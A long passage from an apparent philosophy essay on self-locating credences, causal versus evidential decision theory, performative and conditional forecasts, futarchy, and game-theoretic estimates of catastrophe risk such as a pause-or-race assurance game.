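Bets may not decide between them, because Beauty's break-even price depends on how many tickets the experimenters honor. Suppose that every time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. In 1,000 runs she would typically buy 500 losing tickets and 1,000 winning ones, so she breaks even at two-thirds of a pound per ticket. If the experimenters honor only one ticket per run, she has 500 losers and 500 winners, and breaks even at 50p.

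Halfers and thirders can accept both prices. A halfer who realizes that she will buy twice after tails can calculate that a price of *x* gives her an expected profit of

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*,

and she too will pay up to two-thirds of a pound. She gets into trouble only if she ignores the repetition. In a problem of the same form, Piccione and Rubinstein offer a deal at every awakening that gains $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer who judges each deal separately accepts it every time, and loses 45 cents per run on average.

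*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalizes this result. When payoffs from different awakenings add up, a thirder who considers only what her present act causes always maximizes her expected total, while a halfer who reasons the same way sometimes doesn't. This gives some support to 1/3, but only if Beauty ought to evaluate her acts that way. The paper also discusses a more complicated game in which, according to the game's inventor, the thirder chooses badly and the halfer chooses well.

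The driver's problem depends on the same choice. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) argues that it poses no paradox for halfers. A halfer gives each possible trip its original probability and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. Under the 2/3 plan, his credence that he is at the first exit is 2/3 instead of 3/5, and the plan is still worth 4/3 when he reaches an exit. But if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed, as Aumann and his co-authors recommend, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he will want to abandon the plan. Each credence fits a different way of evaluating acts, so the driver's choice alone doesn't show which credence is correct.

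### Deciding without the credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that Beauty can decide how to act without settling her credence. She needs only three premises, which both sides of the dispute over her credence accept: the coin is fair, her Monday and Tuesday selves will choose alike, and she knows how much she cares about each of them. She then asks which policy she would want all her awakenings to follow.

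If Beauty adds up the winnings from every awakening, she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound for the ticket. If she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average winnings, she should pay up to 50p, because the second ticket adds nothing to the average. So she can bet like a thirder or a halfer because of what she values, whatever she believes about the coin.

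Armstrong also finds a counterpart to the problem of choosing a reference class. If Beauty averages over ten other people as well as her own selves, the most she would pay rises from 50p to about 65p. As the number of other people grows, it approaches two-thirds of a pound.

The same method gives a new reading of the doomsday argument. Suppose each person alive today can buy a ticket that pays £1 if only 200 billion people ever live, and nothing if 200 trillion do. Before taking birth rank into account, the smaller total has a 5% chance. Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings should pay at most 5p. Someone who cares about the average over everyone who ever lives should pay up to 98p, because winnings would be averaged over 200 billion people and losses over 200 trillion. These prices match the credences of 5% and 98% that the two rules gave earlier, but the 98p price reflects a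 concern for averages and is not a reason to expect extinction. Armstrong concludes that we needn't fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities imply.

The main drawback is that the original question goes unanswered. Beauty may just want to know how the coin landed, and someone who asks how long humanity will last may not be planning to bet on it.

The approach also depends on judgments that are hard to make. If Beauty cares only about herself, Armstrong finds that the most she would pay is two-thirds of a pound if she identifies herself by bodily continuity, and half a pound if she identifies herself by psychological continuity. He takes this as a sign that selfishness isn't a stable concept. His treatment of selfish agents also relies on their choices being linked, and a causal decision theorist may object to that. When the agents aren't identical, they also need to agree on how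 to divide the gains from cooperation, and the theory doesn't provide a method for this.

### Adam and the wounded deer

In 2001 Nick Bostrom described cases in which people seem able to control events just by planning how many descendants to have. In one case, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam would like a wounded deer to limp past so that he doesn't have to hunt. They firmly resolve to have a child unless a deer appears.

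Suppose the natural chance that the deer appears is 1 in 1,000. If it appears, only two people will ever live, so everyone is among the first two. If it doesn't, and ten billion people eventually live, only one in five billion is among the first two. Under the self-sampling assumption, Adam's early position therefore favors the deer's appearance by five billion to one. This raises the odds that it will appear to about five million to one, so Adam can confidently wait for it.

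In another of Bostrom's cases, a world government learns of a likely burst of gamma rays that would damage human settlements without wiping them out. It resolves that if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of people who ever live by a large factor. If the burst has a 90% chance and the factor is 1,000, self-sampling reduces the probability to less than 1%. This would let the government prevent disasters with very little effort, since it would probably never have to build the colonies.

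Bostrom initially argued that such conclusions are odd but don't imply psychic powers. Adam's plan doesn't cause the deer to appear, and if one does come, he has no reason to think it would have stayed away without the plan. His credence differs from the natural chance because he also knows his place in human history.

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom gave Adam a way to reject the conclusion. He applied self-sampling to moments in observers' lives and argued that a rational person need not put all such moments in one reference class. If Adam's class leaves out his descendants' moments, his early position is no more surprising with many descendants than with none, and his credence in the deer returns to 1 in 1,000.

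The initial diagnosis removes the absurd causation but still leaves Adam absurdly confident that a deer will appear. Suppose 1,000 couples in separate gardens make the same plan. A deer will appear for about one couple, and about 999 couples who were certain of a deer will be wrong. If Adam knew about the other gardens and included their inhabitants in his reference class, his credence would fall back to about 1 in 1,000. His confidence about a deer outside his own cave would therefore depend on whether there were people elsewhere whom he would never meet.

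Changing the reference class gives a sensible answer, but without an independent principle for choosing the class, people could change it to avoid any conclusion they disliked. The self-indication assumption also cancels the effect, as it does in the doomsday argument, but it favours universes with many observers. Armstrong leaves the case for later work, though his method suggests a simple answer for an Adam who just wants to eat. There is one Adam whether or not the deer comes, and the policy of waiting gets him dinner one time in 1,000, so he should go hunting.

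### Are these credences a matter of choice?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct self-locating credence. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, first sets aside ordinary cases. A woman who wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is can reason from facts about sleep, because a biological process determined when she woke. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam contrasts this with a case in which experimenters make seven duplicates of someone, each with hair dyed a different color, and then destroy the original body. When a duplicate wakes up, she may know every physical fact about the experiment and still not know the color of her own hair. No process put her in one body instead of another, so she can't work out her credences by studying one.

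Adlam finds that practical reasons for choosing a credence only reflect the person's goals. In one example, five copies of a woman are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and fed in proportion to their numbers. Before learning anything about her own weight, each copy bets on what her number is. If all the copies matter equally, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If copies matter in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10. Once the woman has chosen a goal, the credences follow, and no experiment could correct them. By contrast, a gambler who knows exactly what he wants can still be wrong about how often a die lands on six.

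Adlam also denies that reason requires Elga's principle of indifference. The probabilities given by the corresponding rule for ordinary events depend on how one divides the possibilities. One can list a die's outcomes as its six faces or as "one" and "not one", but nobody should give the latter two equal credence. Studying how people throw the die shows which division to use, but one cannot study the duplicates in a similar way. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had already objected that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk.

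David Builes, a defender of indifference, argues that there is no reason to favor one duplicate over another. Adlam replies that no such reason could exist, so reasons don't require equal credences either. Builes adds that if one duplicate is confident that her hair is red, her identical twin will be just as confident that hers is, and they can't both be right. Adlam thinks this disagreement is a problem only for someone who already believes there is one rational credence.

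The best reply to Adlam appeals to accuracy. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) suggests justifying any constraint on self-locating credences by stating an epistemic goal and showing that the credences help to achieve it. Suppose the goal is to make the duplicates' beliefs as accurate as possible. If all seven are certain that their hair is red, six are certain of something false. Their total squared error is lowest if each gives every color a credence of 1/7. A person might reasonably want a heavier copy to win more money, but it is hard to see why a heavier copy's beliefs should matter more.

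Adlam anticipates part of this reply. She allows that epistemic goals may be more constrained than practical ones, but says that the epistemic goal would then fix the credences and leave nothing for evidence to correct. That is true, but a requirement of reason needn't be testable. For example, we don't use experiments to check that credences in heads and tails should add up to 1. So the reply seems to succeed for duplicates in a single world whose facts are known.

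It doesn't settle Sleeping Beauty's credence. If her credence in heads is *h*, her expected squared error, added up over all her awakenings, is

½(1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*²,

which is lowest when *h* is 1/3. If she takes the average error in each run instead, the last term is ½*h*² and the best credence is 1/2. Wanting to be accurate doesn't tell her whether to add or to average. The same gap remains in the doomsday argument, which also compares histories with different numbers of people.

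Adlam holds that people may update purely self-locating credences in any way that keeps them consistent, but Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic rationality* defends a specific rule for updating them. He reports that only this rule maximizes expected accuracy, and that only people who follow it are safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. He also says that he and Chris Meacham, who reached the same rule, don't seem to have convinced anyone. Even if they are right, their rule doesn't by itself determine which credences to start with.

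Adlam's skepticism is also limited to how a possible world's probability should be divided among the positions within it, which she thinks people are free to choose. She thinks there may be a rationally compelling way to assign credences to the worlds themselves, and she suggests that Beauty should therefore keep a credence of 1/2 in heads, even after learning that it is Monday. An official who asks whether an experiment will start an epidemic wants to know what the world is like, not which of several identical people she is, so Adlam's argument gives the official no reason to doubt that her question has a rational answer.

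## Which probabilities does a decision need?

Suppose an official is deciding whether to order a precaution. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.10 if she acts and 0.12 if she waits. If *a* is her act credence, her overall probability is

0.10*a* + 0.12(1 − *a*) = 0.12 − 0.02*a*.

When she is 90% confident that she will act, the overall risk is 0.102. If her confidence drops to 10%, the overall risk rises to 0.118. In both cases, acting lowers the risk from 0.12 to 0.10, so she should act if acting and waiting cost the same.

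If the catastrophe would cost *L* and the precaution costs *c*, acting has an expected value of −0.10*L* − *c* and waiting has one of −0.12*L*. She should act whenever *c* is less than 0.02*L*. For a loss of £50 billion, the precaution is worth up to £1 billion. As Spohn saw, only the conditional probabilities matter here, so she doesn't need her act credence or her overall probability.

### Who needs the overall figure?

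Someone who thinks the official's overall probability is undefined can accept all of this, because the calculation shows only that she can choose without that probability.

Other people may need a probability for what the official will do. Suppose a hospital director is deciding whether to buy supplies that would save 1,000 lives in the catastrophe. If he is 90% confident that the official will act, he puts the risk at 10.2%, and the supplies would save 102 lives on average. If he is only 10% confident, they would save 118 on average. He isn't deciding what the official does, so even Levi would let him predict it. If the official also controlled the supplies, she could compare four plans (acting or waiting, with or without supplies), and again she wouldn't need to predict her own choice.

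She still has to predict what other governments, companies and voters will do after she chooses, and the 0.10 and 0.12 are no more reliable than those predictions.

### Newcomb's problem

The probability of catastrophe "given that she acts" can describe either what her act would bring about or what she could infer from learning that she had acted. The two probabilities usually agree, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

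*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a woman who sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined her and guessed her choice. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nobody can change the contents now.

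Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. If she takes one box, there is a 90% chance that the million is there, so she can expect $900,000. If she takes both, the chance is 10% and she can expect $101,000. But whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gets her $1,000 more.

Evidential decision theory supports taking one box, and causal decision theory supports taking both. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the formulas side by side. In simplified notation, with S standing for each possible state of the world and *v* for value, they are

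evidential value of A = sum of P(S | A) × *v*(S and A),

causal value of A = sum of P(S) × *v*(S and A).

The states in the causal formula must be things the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the box. So a causal theorist needs unconditional probabilities for these background facts, but not for the final outcome. These probabilities can depend on the woman's act credence. The more confident she is that she will take one box, the more confident she should be that the million is there. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect which act is better, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability that the million is there.

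Neal observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. He argues for taking both boxes in any version that could happen today. A modestly accurate predictor is enough, since with these sums evidentialists will take one box if its accuracy is above 50.05%, and Neal thinks statistical patterns in people's choices would allow that. A nearly perfect predictor, he argues, would have to simulate the woman's thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the real woman or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box, so even a causal theorist should take one box.

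The two theories can also disagree about a catastrophe. The official in the earlier example put the risk of an epidemic at 15% if she permitted an experiment and 1% if she refused. Her own laboratory would add only four percentage points, but if she permitted its experiment, her counterparts abroad would probably permit theirs too. If the benefits of the experiment would justify an increase of up to ten points, a causal theorist will permit it, because she would cause an increase of only four. An evidential theorist will refuse, because the risk is 14 points higher given that she permits it than given that she refuses. Both can have definite probabilities, but they disagree about which ones to use.

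### When expecting an act makes it look worse

In other cases, the causal ranking depends on the act credence. The best-known is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. Armendt quotes their story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment had been in Aleppo all along. Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions.

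Khan's version has a woman called Tereza, who values survival at 10 and would pay a cost of 1 to flee.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time. An evidential theorist stays, because staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. She thinks she will almost certainly die either way, so she may as well save the cost of the journey.

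A causal theorist's ranking depends on what Tereza expects to do, and whichever option she expects to take, the other ranks higher. If she is sure that she will stay, she should think Death is 99% likely to come to Damascus, which makes fleeing worth 8.9 and staying 0.1. If she is sure that she will flee, staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9.

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, considers such cases fatal to the theory. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he very strongly prefers living with them to dying, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

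Egan gives no figures for this case, but suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 1% likely if he doesn't. While he expects not to press, he puts his chance of being a psychopath at 1%, and the causal value of pressing is 9. Once he expects to press, the chance rises to 90% and the value falls to −80.

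Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because Paul would be choosing what he confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Evidential decision theory also implies that Paul should not press, but Egan rejects it because of other cases. In one, a condition causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist would refuse to smoke just to avoid bad news about her health. Egan concludes that causal and evidential decision theory are both wrong, and regrets that he has no alternative to offer.

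Ahmed (2010) replies in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. But the cases seem to differ, because someone who has decided to take both boxes still thinks that taking both is better than taking one, whereas Paul, once he has decided to press, thinks that he shouldn't.

The causal ranking depends on an act credence only if the act is evidence about some fact that it doesn't affect, and which act is best depends on that fact. A naval commander might be in this position if she can defend only one of two ports and an enemy who has studied how she thinks has already chosen which one to attack. The more she leans towards defending the northern port, the more reason she has to expect an attack on the southern one. The official with the precaution isn't in this position if acting lowers the risk by 0.02 whatever the unknown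 facts are.

### Deliberating until the credence settles

Armendt defends causal decision theory by looking at when Paul makes each calculation. Pressing was worth 9 given the credences Paul had before he felt inclined to press. The inclination is new evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and a rational choice should use everything he believes when he makes it. In Armendt's view, Egan takes advice that was right before the inclination and applies it afterwards, when the theory no longer supports it.

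The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a theory of how such deliberation could proceed. Paul starts with some credence that he will press and calculates what each act is worth. He then slightly raises his credence in the act that looks better, adjusts his credence that he is a psychopath to match, and calculates again. He stops when both acts look equally good.

With the figures above, pressing has an expected value of zero when Paul's chance of being a psychopath is 10%, which happens when his act credence is about 10.1%. If his act credence is lower, pressing looks attractive and the credence rises, and if it is higher, the credence falls. The stopping point is a self-consistent credence, like the self-consistent forecast of an analyst whose alarm makes people careful. Large corrections can overshoot in both cases, but Armendt notes that deliberation will settle if the corrections shrink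 suitably over time.

In the original Death in Damascus, where fleeing costs nothing, the man settles at a credence of 1/2. With Tereza's values, staying and fleeing are equally good when Death has a 45% chance of going to Aleppo, so her credence that she will flee settles at about 44.9%. (Khan gives 47.4%, which is close to what one gets if dying in Aleppo counts as 0 instead of −1.)

Defenders of this approach disagree about what a person should do at that point. Armendt thinks she faces a tie and may pick either act. Khan reports that Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce prescribe a mixed act, which on Joyce's account means letting a chance device choose with the right probabilities, if she has one. Schwarz thinks a rational Paul ends up undecided about the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath, so causal decision theory doesn't tell him to press.

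This answers the charge that a causal theorist must press, but it still allows him to. Suppose 1,000 people like Paul, each in a separate world, reach the stopping point and about 100 of them press. About 90 of those 100 will be psychopaths and will die. If a lottery had chosen the 100 instead, only about ten would have died, and the gains and losses would have roughly balanced. Each person calculates as if a lottery chose who presses, despite knowing that most of those who press are psychopaths. A causal theorist may insist that each of them reasoned correctly about what pressing would cause, but refraining looks like the better policy. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) describes how cases like Paul's have led philosophers to propose many changes to the theory, or to reject it.

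Whether act credences exist also matters most in these cases. If Levi is right and Paul has no act credences while he deliberates, he can say only that his chance of being a psychopath is between 1% and 90%. Pressing is then worth between 9 and −80, so the causal formula doesn't rank his options.

### Warnings and predictions

An official who relies on forecasters needs at least a warning, which gives the risk if no one acts, and a prediction, which allows for what people will probably do. Forecasters often publish only one of these. The analyst who was 95% confident that governments would sign the treaty would give a warning of 20% and a prediction of about 3%, and either figure alone could mislead the official.

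In 2016 Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for a tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. The "millennium bug", for example, might have caused serious trouble if programmers hadn't spent years fixing old software. Schubert thought that people who worry about human extinction may share the bias, which would be one reason for them to worry less.

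Schubert's examples are mostly disasters that people averted. Other disasters, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, came despite warnings. To find out whether forecasters have this bias, someone would need to collect past warnings without first looking at how things turned out. Schubert also saw that a conditional warning can be too weak to move people. Those who hear that disaster will follow "if nobody acts" know that somebody will act, so a flat prediction of disaster may move them more.

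*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert's, suggests that climate scientists face this dilemma. Their forecasts have helped bring about investment in green technology, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. If the scientists allowed for that investment in their forecasts, they might discourage it. The essay recommends conditional forecasts, one for each way society might respond. It also suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated conditions, because some people assume heavy spending on safety or strict regulation and others don't.

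The fixed-point theorems show that when people respond continuously to an unconditional forecast, it can still be correct after they have reacted. A reader of the essay raised this as an objection. The better reason to publish conditional forecasts is that the official can see from them how much her choice matters.

Conditional forecasts can also help when no single forecast would be correct, as with the government that acts at a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, in which policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast of Covid-19 cases is alarming enough. A forecaster who predicts what will happen both with and without distancing can be right whatever the policymakers do.

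For this to work, the forecast must influence the outcome only through the condition, and no outside factor may affect both the condition and the outcome. Suppose frightened people also stay at home without being told to. The number of cases without a distancing order then depends on how frightening the forecast was, so the forecaster has to specify how people behave as well as what the government orders. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which things can influence which, she can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when both requirements are met.

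### What a policy reveals about the world

A conditional forecast can be correct and still give bad advice. Suppose the official's precaution lowers the risk by two percentage points whether or not rival states are behaving recklessly:

| | She acts | She waits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are careful | 5% | 7% |
| Rivals are reckless | 15% | 17% |

If the rivals are as likely to be careful as reckless, these figures average to the original 10% and 12%. Suppose an outside forecaster knows that the official receives secret reports and tends to act when they are alarming. He thinks the rivals are 80% likely to be reckless if she acts and 20% likely if she waits. His probability of catastrophe is then 13% given that she acts and 9% given that she waits. Both figures are correct conditional probabilities, but an official who used them to decide would wait, which would raise the risk.

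Statisticians write P(catastrophe | do(act)) for the probability that a catastrophe would happen if someone brought the act about regardless of what the secret reports said. In this example it is 10%, while P(catastrophe | act) is 13%.

This problem affects futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by using prediction markets. In one market, people bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and they get their money back if it doesn't. A second market does the same for the alternative. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of bets on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect the danger of combat between American and Russian forces, but also traders' belief that the order was a sign he was in a mood to do other dangerous things. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a case where whether Kim Jong-un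 stays in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of election and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. Traders would then link her election to a nuclear attack, even though electing her did nothing to cause one.

Promising to do whatever the market favors doesn't remove the problem. Imagine two coins, with a contract on each that pays $1 for heads. The organizers will toss only the coin whose contract has the higher price, and they will refund everyone who bought the other contract. A trader knows coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but she will pay more for the contract on coin B, because if B always lands tails, other traders may find out and push that contract's price down, in which case she gets her money back.

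The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, replied that market prices will converge on whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use that estimate. His reply revives the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. His advice is also poor for the official in the example, because the traders would treat her choice as a clue to secret reports she has already read.

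Since she has already read the reports, her choice gives her no further evidence about her rivals. If she concludes from the reports that the rivals are 80% likely to be reckless, she puts the risk at 13% if she acts and 15% if she waits, so she acts. Ellery Eells used a similar idea to defend evidential decision theory. He argued that a hidden cause can influence a person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so if she already knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. An evidential theorist would then smoke in Egan's example and take both boxes in Newcomb's. Khan examines a version of this defense in which the person learns her beliefs and desires by deliberating. He finds that it reconciles evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus only with more questionable assumptions.

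### Forecasts that nobody can score

When an official acts, nobody can observe what would have happened if she had waited, so nobody can check whether the forecast for waiting was right. The forecast can still be right or wrong. Boeken and colleagues define it causally, as what would happen if someone made her wait, so it has a value even if she was certain to act.

This gives experts an opportunity to mislead. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that because only one decision will be made, an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk. An expert believes that the risk is 40% under policy A and 90% under policy B, and her penalty is the squared error of her forecast for the policy the minister adopts. If she is honest, the minister adopts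 A and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she instead claims that the risk under A is 95%, the minister adopts B, her expected penalty is 0.09, and nobody tests her false forecast for A.

One remedy is to reward the expert partly for how well things turn out, so that she wants the minister to choose well. Boeken and colleagues show that a suitable mixture of this reward and an ordinary accuracy score can make correct forecasts her best strategy, if the conditions cut off the forecast's own influence. Chen and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2011, in which the minister chooses partly at random. For example, he could adopt the policy with the lower forecast risk 99% of the time and the other policy 1% of the time, and count an error about the rarely chosen policy 99 times as heavily. The expert then does best by forecasting honestly for both policies. With a catastrophe at stake, however,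 the minister would occasionally have to adopt the policy he thought more dangerous.

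## What is the probability when many people's choices produce the outcome?

The official with the precaution could treat other governments' conduct as one more thing to predict. Prediction is harder when those governments are also trying to predict her. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous technology or race ahead with it. The payoffs, with A's first, already allow for the danger:

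| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The chance of catastrophe is 1% if both states pause and 30% otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each state would pause if it were sure the other would.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. "Both pause" and "both race" are equilibria, and there is a third. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 2/3. If each state has a 2/3 chance of pausing, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and both pause with probability 4/9. Since

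P(catastrophe) = 0.30 − 0.29 × P(both pause),

the three equilibria give risks of 1%, 30% and about 17%.

An analyst who knows the payoffs perfectly still can't tell which probability to report, just as when there are several self-consistent forecasts. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) finds even a single equilibrium puzzling. Each player will play its part only if it expects the other to, which he calls "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling."

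### What might decide between pausing and racing

A should pause if its credence that B will pause is above 2/3, and race if it is below. If A has no idea what B will do and gives each option a probability of 1/2, racing is worth 2.5 and pausing 2. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten would call racing risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do either. So two governments that know nothing about each other may well race, although both would prefer that both pause.

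History can give the two states a better basis for their estimates, because past conduct is ordinary evidence about what the other side will do. If both have paused in every previous crisis, each may put the other's chance of pausing at 90%, and both will pause again. A record of broken agreements has the opposite effect. In either case, acting on the evidence tends to prolong the pattern.

Announcements are weaker evidence than they look. Even if A intends to race, it gets 3 instead of 2 if B pauses. A therefore has a reason to promise to pause even when it plans to race, and B has a reason to discount the promise. A treaty with inspections could do more. Suppose inspectors would expose a racing state, and sanctions would then reduce its payoff by 1. Racing would then have an expected payoff of 1 + *q*, so pausing would be better whenever *q* is above 1/3, and a government with no idea what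 its rival will do should pause.

The sanctions also show why the third equilibrium makes a poor forecast. In that equilibrium, each state pauses with whatever probability makes the other indifferent between pausing and racing. Sanctions make racing less attractive, yet this probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and the risk rises from 17% to about 27%. The equilibrium is also fragile. Without sanctions, a government even slightly more than 2/3 confident that the other will pause would definitely pause. An analyst might still report 17% as an average over what she thinks the two states may do, but she needs evidence about those states.

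### Can a player have a probability for her opponent's move?

Such an average assumes that people can assign ordinary probabilities to an intelligent opponent's moves, which game theorists have disagreed about. Nau (2011) describes the conflict in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*. Subjective probability theory allows a person any internally consistent beliefs, while in game theory her beliefs are supposed to fit an equilibrium.

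Kadane and Larkey took the first side in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). As Levi explains in his chapter *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997), they held that a player should maximize expected value given her probabilities for the other players' moves, and that no principle of rationality determines those probabilities. On this view, whether her opponents are rational is an empirical question, and so is what they want. Players who follow this advice need not reach an equilibrium. For example, A might pause because it is 80% confident that B will pause, while B races because it is only 50% confident that A will pause. Each has acted sensibly on its own credences, and the risk is 30%.

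Harsanyi replied the same year in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that game theory works out what it means to act rationally among people who expect each other to be rational, and that Kadane and Larkey were discarding this information about the players. He added that even when players don't expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

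How much A can learn from knowing that B is rational depends on the game. If racing were better for B whatever A did, A could predict from B's rationality alone that B would race. In the assurance game, B's best choice depends on what it believes about A, so A learns very little from B's rationality. Kadane and Larkey have the better case here, because A has to study B's record, B's politics and intelligence reports. Kadane, Levi and colleagues argue in *Elicitation for games* (2011) that one can find out a player's probabilities for her opponents' moves in exactly the same way as her probabilities for anything else.

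In practice, an analyst can use both ideas. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a method in which she works through the problem from her opponent's side and assigns probabilities to whatever she doesn't know about the opponent's goals and beliefs. Suppose A's analysts think B is 80% confident that A will pause, but they don't know how much B would gain by racing alone and consider any value from 2 to 5 equally likely. If the value is *x*, B will pause when 4 × 0.8 > 0.8*x* + 2 × 0.2, or when *x* < 3.5. So they put the chance that B will pause at 50% and advise A to race.

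The 80% is the weak point because it is A's estimate of what B thinks about A, and B's analysts need a similar estimate of what A thinks about B.

### Aumann's outside observer

Aumann avoids this regress by describing the game as an outside observer would. Each possible scenario specifies everything that any player is uncertain about, including what every player does. The observer doesn't know what the players will choose, so she assigns probabilities to all their choices. The players are still free to choose as they like.

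Aumann says that a player in this model predicts the others' choices from the information that led to her own choice, as did the official who had read secret reports about her rivals. She may seem to be treating the choice itself as evidence, because she knows what she has chosen and uses everything she knows to predict the others.

Aumann makes two main assumptions. The first is that every player maximizes her expected payoff and that this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second is that the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because their information differs. He proves that the observer's probabilities must then describe a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player, knowing her own part, would expect to gain by departing from it. For example, the two states might both pause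 if a summit succeeds and both race if it fails. After a successful summit, each state pauses because it expects the other to pause.

This result helps a forecaster little with the assurance game, because the summit could have any chance of success, so the risk of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Aumann's assumptions do limit the chance that the states fail to coordinate. The probability that exactly one pauses is at most 4/9, its value in the third equilibrium.

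A forecaster taking the outside view needs to know how the choices are linked. Suppose each state has a 2/3 chance of pausing. The risk is 17.1% if their choices are independent, but only 10.7% if they always make the same choice. It is 20.3% if they make the same choice as rarely as those chances allow, though Aumann's assumptions rule this case out.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also shows that without a common prior, two rational players can each expect to win 3 in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

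Nau and McCardle try to derive the common prior from betting in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990). A player who pauses shows that she would accept a bet that pays what pausing turns out to be worth to her minus what racing would have been worth. The bet's payoff depends on her opponent's move and only adds to her existing reason to pause, so it avoids the problem with bets on one's own act. Nau and McCardle prove that if the players never choose in a way that lets an outsider take money from them as a group without risk, they behave as if they shared a prior. But it isn't obvious that each player should care about the group's losses. Two people who disagree about a horse race may both be glad to bet with a bookmaker, even if he is sure to profit from the two bets combined.

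Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that Aumann's prior cannot belong to the players, because it would give each player a probability for her own act. Liu concludes that the theorist's viewpoint and the player's cannot be merged. Liu later defended, with Price, the view that a person has no probability for her own act while deliberating about it.

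Liu may be right about this, but it causes little trouble in the assurance game. A's president can be 2/3 confident that B will pause, and can judge how much B trusts her, without having any credence about her own choice. The risk is then 10.7% if she pauses and 30% if she races. An outsider who gives her a 2/3 chance of pausing can take the weighted average and report 17.1%.

### When one person hardly matters

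Few people are in the president's position. In the 2026 discussion that produced the "Zimbabwe" example, one defender of p(doom) wrote that the risk would probably differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst future conduct. When someone objected that international action could reduce the risk substantially, he agreed, but said that even if he did all he could to bring about or prevent such action, he would barely change its chance of happening. Another participant had been telling people that it made no sense to give a probability to something that depends on one's own actions. He admitted that they had a pretty good reply, which was to ask whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent.

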